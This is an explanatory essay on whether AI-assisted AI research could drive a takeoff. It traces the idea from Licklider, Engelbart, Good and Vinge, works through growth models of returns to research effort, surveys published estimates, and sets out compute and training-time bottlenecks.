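# AI-assisted researchers building better AI: a feedback loop as a path to takeoff

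## The loop from better tools to better AI: how it works and where the idea came from

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI for a large part of their work, including writing code, running experiments and sorting training data. If this makes them more productive, they can build a better AI sooner, and the better AI should make them more productive again, in a repeating loop.

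Some people fear, and others hope, that this kind of loop will end in a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than before, perhaps until they are far beyond human level. The extreme version has been called an "intelligence explosion" since the 1960s. The term now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Much of the writing about it starts when AI can do all AI research without people. The loop starts much earlier, while people still do some of the research, and whether it could produce a takeoff from there is a separate question.

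### One turn of the loop

A turn of the loop begins when an AI company finishes training a model and gives it to its own staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that the leading companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

The staff then use the model to work on its successor. Toner and colleagues divide that work roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, improve efficiency and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas get computing power and interpret unexpected results. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering, especially coding.

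Some of this help contributes directly to training the next model. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives a score. He could not have made nearly as many by himself. Companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, which used to require human judgement.

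The researchers learn from the experiments which changes in method or data are worth keeping. They build those changes into a new training run, and if the resulting model is better, it replaces the one the staff were using. In the next turn of the loop, the new model is faster or better at the tasks people had already handed over, and people can hand over some tasks that the earlier model could not do.

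The loop closes only if the new model is better at research in particular, because improvement in an unrelated skill, such as writing poems, does not help build the next model. The time each turn takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the "generation time" and argues that earlier work neglected it, and that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

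Some observers, Toner and colleagues report, consider the use of AI to build better AI mundane. They compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which spared people from writing machine code, or to spreadsheets, which replaced paper. Programmers have long used software to write better software without setting off explosive progress. The comparison works for a tool that speeds up a fixed set of chores, but it gets weaker if each new model can take on more kinds of work. AI companies also know their models' strengths and can tailor the next version to their own work, which most spreadsheet users can't do.

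### From tools to agents to AI alone

The use of AI in AI research can be divided into three stages by who does the work. In the first, people do the work with AI as a tool. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, of how its own work has changed, dates this use of chatbots to 2023–2025, when staff asked for short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. People made every decision and still did most of the typing.

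In the next stage, people direct agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. From 2025, agents at Anthropic could write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. In engineering, people at Anthropic still supply the goal but can leave the method to Claude. Anthropic says Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing the goals.

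In the last stage, called "recursive self-improvement", AI designs and builds its own more capable successor with little or no human involvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI has announced a related goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The loop with people in it covers both the tools and the agents. It may lead to recursive self-improvement, but that is not guaranteed, and there is no sharp border between the two. Toner and colleagues chose not to separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one in part of the job, because real workflows mix both. The same person may ask a chatbot a question in the morning and leave a dozen agents running overnight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did propose a border, the "crossover", in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence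 6*, a summary of his chapter, describes it as the point when much of the work of improving the AI comes from the AI itself.

### Uplift is not the pace of progress

A good deal of confusion about the loop comes from treating three quantities as one.

Uplift is how many times more of the same kind of work a person gets done with AI than without it. Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data, code and training methods, with hardware held fixed. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, as algorithms became more efficient, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run grew more than threefold a year over five years. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve from all causes combined, measured as a multiple of some earlier baseline.

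A gain in one of these does not necessarily produce an equal gain in the next. If each member of a team gets three times as much done, but their experiments have to wait for the same chips as before, or the extra work goes into projects that were not worth doing without AI, software progress will rise by much less than three times. If software progress doubles, and software and hardware had each supplied half of the yearly gain in capabilities, the overall pace of progress rises to 1.5 times the old one, because the hardware half has not changed. The overall pace can also rise without any uplift if a company buys more chips.

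Even within one person's working day, the overall speedup is smaller than the speedup on the tasks that AI helps with. By Amdahl's law, from computer science, speeding up one part of a process saves time only in proportion to how long that part used to take. If tasks that took a share *p* of the time become *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a research task takes ten hours, four of them coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster. The coding then takes half an hour and the other work still takes six, so the speed-up for the whole task is 10/6.5, or about 1.5. Even if the coding took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7. Speeding up more of the task would help much more. If a later model also did half of the remaining six hours of work 8 times faster, the task would take a little under four hours and the speed-up would be 2.6.

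Anthropic has met the law in practice: as its staff produced more code with Claude, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

Amdahl's law is simple arithmetic, but it assumes a fixed list of tasks, and people disagree about how that list will change. At the workshop, Toner and colleagues repeatedly found participants talking past each other on this. Some pictured the automated share growing until nothing was left for people to do, with the boost from AI rising from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far beyond. Others thought that people would still have to do certain work, such as devising whole new research programmes, and that this would hold everything else to a manageable speed. A third, "expanding pie" view was that progress may be very fast, but researchers will keep discovering that it needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. A report of rapid automation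 in coding is consistent with all three views, which is a large part of why the disagreement has been so hard to settle.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a research partnership between people and machines began as a hope about computers in general. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once the graphs were ready, he could see the answer at once. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed giving this preparatory work to machines, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results.

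By Amdahl's law, a machine that did the clerical 85% instantly would have made him between six and seven times faster, though the 85% comes from his diary alone, as he admitted. He also wrote that clerical feasibility had decided, to an embarrassing extent, which problems he attempted. Better tools would therefore also have changed what he worked on, an effect the calculation leaves out.

Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day. Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He guessed that this would last 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. His paper does not describe a feedback loop, because its computers help with science and engineering in general and he does not single out the building of better computers.

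An early version of the loop came from Douglas Engelbart, the engineer at the Stanford Research Institute whose group later developed the computer mouse. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a programme for raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Computers were only one part of it; skills, methods and ways of organising work were to develop together with the tools. The research plan, which has sections on a "basic regenerative feature" and on "tools developed and tools used", proposed that the group building the tools should use them to build the next ones. Engelbart later called this strategy "bootstrapping". It is recognisably the same loop, at the stage where people use tools to build better tools.

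Engelbart's feedback loop did not lead to runaway progress. Decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson and titled one of his essays "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". That seems fair, because a mouse and a screen full of windows make it easier to handle text and diagrams but help rather little with the hard thinking needed to invent their replacements. The loop from better tools to better AI depends on whether today's AI helps more with that thinking.

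The idea of an explosion comes from another source, the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already made the core argument that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, tightened the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

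The first step of Good's argument follows directly from his definition, but the definition assumes the hard part, a machine better than every human at everything. The argument doesn't cover a machine that is better than its makers at some parts of the design work and worse at others, which is what AI companies have now. It also doesn't address how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If the problems get much harder, a better designer may make no faster progress.

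Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the ideas of human-computer partnership and an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. People usually pictured it coming from an AI project, but he pointed out that there were several other routes. One was "intelligence amplification", the joint improvement of people with their computers and networks, which he considered very likely easier than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on people should be easier than building a mind from nothing. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. Like some other early writers, Vinge also included biological improvement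 of the human brain among the routes, but that is much slower than improving software.

Vinge thought having humans in the loop would bring superhuman intelligence sooner. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer than AI, but he ended up unconvinced. Amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

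None of these texts settles how long the middle period lasts. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), addressed that question in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Applied to the loop, this means that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should arrive before AI that is great at it, and should already have large effects. His testable criterion for a "slow" takeoff was that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this growth would be faster than any in economic history.

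In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered the post passage by passage. He could accept that a mediocre version comes first, but he disputed the length of the gap before a better one, which he thought might be a month, or an hour. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron yields 0.999 new ones on average, about one in 22,000 is left after ten thousand generations. If each yields 1.001, there are about 22,000 for every one at the start. The feedback makes the outputs of two nearly identical reactors wildly different.

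Yudkowsky and Christiano also read the evidence from evolution differently. Yudkowsky argued that a small change in design can bring a huge change in ability, because chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano explained the gap by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in that way, whereas AI developers constantly work on usefulness and will pick up any improvement early.

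Events have favoured Christiano on the narrow question of whether a mediocre stage would last long enough to notice. Researchers at the leading companies were already using AI to speed up AI research in mid-2025, and this has gone on for well over a year without a runaway. Yudkowsky had already replied that people can always find some precursor in hindsight, and that its existence does not make the next step gradual. The neutron example leaves that possibility open, because a loop just below the threshold can look stable for a long time. It also reduces the dispute to a number, how much further improvement each round of improvement brings.

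## Growth models: when the loop speeds up and when it levels off

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much further improvement each round of improvement brings. Economists can quantify this because they have long studied how research raises productivity even as each advance makes the next one harder to find. When their equations are applied to AI, the loop keeps accelerating if the improvement from each round is above a certain threshold, even if nobody hires more researchers. Below that threshold, the loop raises software progress to a faster rate and then levels off.

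### The equation behind most of the models

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, *A* stands for the level of software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it by algorithmic efficiency: if developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Judged by the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Its growth rate is

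growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where ^ means "to the power of", *L* is effective research labour and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast. Below 1, extra researchers help less because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

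Ideas get harder to find because researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones first. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) describes two such one-time gains in AI: deleting duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have also needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress.

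Steady progress therefore needs a growing workforce. The growth rate stays constant only if the rise in *L*^λ offsets the fall in *A*^(−β), which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio, *r*, is the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.2, a workforce that grows 10% a year brings software growth of about 12% a year. If the workforce stops growing, software still improves, but more slowly every year.

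### Adding the help from AI

In the loop, better software also makes the researchers more productive. Let *H* be the human workforce, and let AI multiply its work by an uplift proportional to *A*^ε, so that (in suitable units)

*L* = *H* × *A*^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the percentage gain in uplift from a 1% gain in software. For example, if software improved ninefold while uplift rose from 1 to 2, ε would be about 0.3. Substituting for *L* in Jones's equation gives

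growth rate of *A* = δ × *H*^λ × *A*^(λε − β)

The exponent on *A* is now λε − β, where λε comes from better tools and β from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because λ = *r*β, the exponent equals β(*r*ε − 1), which is positive when *r*ε is greater than 1 and negative when it is less than 1.

As long as *r*ε is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, because each improvement in software raises the growth rate even if the number of people stays the same.

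If *r*ε is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the tools get better. With a fixed workforce, growth slows down, though less quickly than it would without AI. With a workforce that grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of software, *g*, settles where the two forces cancel:

λ*n* = (β − λε) × *g*, and so *g* = *rn* / (1 − *r*ε)

Without the loop, *g* would be *rn*. The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − *r*ε).

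Following the loop round by round gives the same result. A 1% larger workforce makes the software *r*% better. This makes everyone *r*ε% more productive, as if the workforce had grown by another *r*ε%, which improves the software again. The total effect is 1 + *r*ε + (*r*ε)² + …, which is finite only if *r*ε is below 1. The product *r*ε corresponds to the number of new neutrons per neutron in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor.

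The table works this out for *r* = 1.2. The values of ε are illustrations, not estimates.

| ε | Gain in uplift when software doubles | *r*ε | Long-run growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 0.48 | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 0.84 | 6.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 0.96 | 25 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 1.08 | keeps accelerating |

Near the threshold, a small error in ε can change the forecast from a very fast but steady growth rate, at 0.8, to an explosion, at 0.9. A survey or trial probably couldn't be precise enough to tell those two values apart. The table also doesn't show how long the change in growth takes. The growth rate rises gradually to its new level, and slowly if the workforce is growing slowly. Below the threshold, the loop only multiplies the growth that hiring brings, so if hiring stops, growth eventually fades.

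The derivation's weakest assumption is that ε is constant. If AI speeds up only coding, the uplift soon reaches a limit by Amdahl's law, so ε falls towards zero and the feedback fades. For ε to stay high, each improvement in AI must let people hand over new kinds of work.

### Full automation as a special case

Once AI does all the research, effective labour no longer depends on the number of people. Suppose that every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so labour is proportional to *A*. This is the case ε = 1, and the threshold becomes *r* > 1. If the improvements make AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues get the same result by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the capability gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

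Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration in this model. The loop passes the threshold at ε = 0.83 if *r* = 1.2 and at ε = 0.53 if *r* = 1.9, and in both cases people are still doing part of the work. If *r* is below 1, even full automation doesn't produce acceleration unless ε rises above 1. That could happen if researchers' intelligence matters more than their number, since, as Chan and colleagues note, a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

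### How large is *r*?

Estimating *r* requires measures of research effort and software progress, and there is no good data on either for AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort and combined it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central values for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The central value is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

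All three central values are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. Even that result depends on which papers are counted. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that effort. Ho and Whitfill think the true returns may be higher than measured, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, and slower growth in effort for the same progress means a larger *r*. They had only an average rate of progress for each field and had to assume it was constant.

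They also looked at OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, compute grew about 3.7-fold, and training efficiency improved about threefold. If compute is given a weight of two-thirds in research effort, roughly its share of spending, *r* is just under 1. Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs and a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an early argument that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

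A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. In a software-only loop, labour would grow much faster than compute. If the two combine in the simplest way economists use, with two-thirds of the weight on compute, doubling labour alone has only a third of the effect of doubling both. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut all their estimates to a third, which puts every one below 1. This may be too pessimistic, since it is unclear how far labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite answers depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

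One reason to expect a higher *r* is that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as further training on particular skills and better use of tools. Still, an *r* above 1 is much better supported for the case where compute keeps growing than for the case where all progress must come from software.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what Ho and Whitfill's central values would mean if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises with *A* to the power of λ − β, or 0.39. Each time software doubles, it grows 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

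The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The timing is less certain than *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would not change, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

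The calculation also leaves out compute and data, and it depends on *r* holding steady while software improves more than 300-fold. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The calculation also omits an effect that works in the other direction, because it starts from today's pace as if replacing people with AI made no immediate difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's current computing capacity could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed as much computing power as today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands, so a workforce that large would probably speed up research immediately, before any feedback.

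### Is the loop near the threshold now?

None of this gives a value for ε while people are still in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate it by dividing the loop into three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise capabilities, and higher capabilities add research effort. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, and multiply the three. If the product is above 1, AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more people or compute. This is the condition *r*ε > 1, with ε split into two measurable parts.

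They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. A model needs roughly 15% more effective compute (chips and better algorithms together) to gain one point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if the switch made its research 15% more productive.

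The real gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found any uplift in engineering, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold uplift is about 9% a point.

In the formula for a loop below the threshold, 9% corresponds to an *r*ε of about 0.56, which would make long-run software growth 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. This is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, 9% more labour means only about 3% more effort, and the loop would multiply growth by 1.2.

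Other uncertainties make the threshold look closer. If *r* is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the loop needs only about 8% a point, so the 9% would already be enough. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think ε is increasing because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They write that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

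Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model building much more than others and to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would only double. The acceleration would stop there unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, chip-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

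The acceleration could also last but stay narrow. The loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, and much of that research has quick, automatic tests of success. AI could improve rapidly at such tasks, and in mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at messier work. Software would then be taking off by the equation's measure, but the wider economy would change far less.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

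Another difficulty with using a single number for software is that, in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute, so improvement at a task AI could already do counts as efficiency. People do the remaining tasks. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed.

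In this model, efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very few resources for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli derives a separate return for each quantity, comparable to *r*, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

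The model is especially relevant to the loop with people in it, because AI never does all of the research. Growth can still explode if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough, since the same staff can concentrate on fewer tasks. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. Halving the human share raises the maximum research output about sixfold at Tadepalli's value of 0.61, but only doubles it at zero, where every task is indispensable.

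Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizon to software and the rest to compute, which gives a capability return of 3.45. Even with an elasticity of substitution of zero, the return would be about 1.35.

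The efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. One of the estimates behind it puts the yearly improvement at about 3.2-fold, while another finds about 9% after excluding gains that depend on training ever larger models. Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the efficiency return fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates disagree.

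I would be wrong to treat the capability result as secure, though.

 

The growth model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, but an AI that succeeds half the time on METR's tests still leaves researchers with some of that work. The growth model also leaves out experiment compute. And because it defines capability as covering only what people can already do, an AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as more efficient, which may understate what it could contribute.

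### When chips and money join the loop

All of these calculations hold hardware fixed. But better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and AI can also help design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several fields of research so that progress in one helps the others, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could.

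Cunningham and colleagues' version adds the loops' contributions together. If the software loop supplies 0.56 of the required total of 1, the loops through revenue, chips and data must supply the other 0.44. Those loops are slower because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields produce a singularity, the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite, within six years. The result depends on how the model combines human and AI tasks. In a column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that their formula rules out bottlenecks, where slow human tasks hold back everything else. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off. They find that automation can still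 overcome them if it reaches new tasks quickly enough. They also note that a loop only just above the threshold may take many decades to have a large effect on output, so a singularity in the equations need not mean a fast takeoff.

### How fast the loop can turn

Jones's equation assumes that progress is continuous and that every improvement helps immediately. It also doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. But as Ho and Whitfill note, even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

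In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University models the loop as a series of separate turns instead of a smooth flow. If each turn takes a fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any finite date, because only a finite number of turns fit before that date. In the smooth equation, any *r*ε above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date.

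Growth can still become infinite in a finite time if the turns of the loop get shorter quickly enough. Ord cites an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Ord thinks the time per turn is very unlikely to approach zero in practice, because designing, training and testing a model all take some minimum time.

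Once turns reach that minimum length, growth depends on how much each one adds. Suppose that every turn improves software by half and that the turns shorten from six months to one month, but no further. At first, software improves 2.25-fold a year. Growth accelerates while the turns get shorter, then steadies at about 130-fold a year once they stop shortening. Ord considers this kind of path plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau as AI runs out of room to improve.

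While the loop is running, it is hard to tell which path growth is following. Growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30% a month show that progress is accelerating, but not where it will end. The same progress can also look different depending on the measure. The standard rating for chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent, calculated from the same games, have risen exponentially. The time each turn of the loop takes is easier to measure than intelligence, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report it, especially for their main training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows.

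## What could slow the loop: compute, training time and work that resists automation

The growth equations treat research effort as a single quantity that AI can multiply. But research also needs chips for experiments, months for training runs to finish, and people for whatever AI can't yet do. If any of these stays scarce, more AI labour helps less, and the loop could stall even with a high *r*.

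### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI multiplied a research team's labour a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, the team could use the extra labour to replace some experiments, by choosing better ones or designing smaller ones. But the extra labour would achieve little if every promising idea eventually needed a large test.

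The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes where research lies between these two cases. The table gives an example in which labour and compute start in balance and have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour and no new chips | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

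Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, the supply of chips caps research effort. A loop with fixed chips could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case even a fixed human workforce with no AI would produce an explosion, which is hard to believe. With substitutes, *r* must exceed 1 for the loop to keep accelerating, as usual.

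In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down buys more compute per employee, and the increase is larger when compute replaces labour more easily. Based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

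They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The answer reverses because compute gets cheaper in one version and more expensive in the other. Over the period, the share of spending that went to wages shrank and the share that went to compute grew. The price of a single calculation fell sharply, so by that measure companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace labor. But frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell. If chips become ten times cheaper and the largest model needs a hundred times as much compute, a test at full size costs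 ten times as much. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The version that uses raw compute has better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure.

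The data are thin in both cases. Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year (1 to 3, at OpenAI in 2024), and they applied it to every company and year. An error in that ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be off. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year may use different definitions of research and training, but the gap between the two figures shows how little outsiders know about how the company divided its compute.

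The first estimate of σ, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would put a ceiling on the loop. At 0.89 the ceiling would be high, about 270 times the original research effort in the example above. For at least the first few years of a takeoff, the size of σ matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

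Learning more from small experiments would remove the compute limit. A company that can trust results from models a thousandth the size of its largest can run a thousand times as many tests, and AI systems might become better than people at extrapolating from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models. Better algorithms alone don't remove the limit, because they make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

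Some improvements, however, help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also work out an extreme case, in which an algorithm raises capabilities only as far as the available training compute allows. In that case, progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, however good the researchers were.

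A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu plan trials to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, but such experiments are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could run that survey in a week. If doubling either one alone would bring little progress and doubling both would bring a lot, the two are complements.

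If experiments limit the speed of research, the loop depends on how quickly new chips arrive. The world's stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would allow fast progress but not an explosion from software alone. That growth depends on money and political consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects.

### Work that has to wait its turn

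More chips can't shorten every step in the loop. A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If preparing the next model takes another three months, the loop turns about twice a year. AI that did all the preparation instantly would raise that to at most four times a year.

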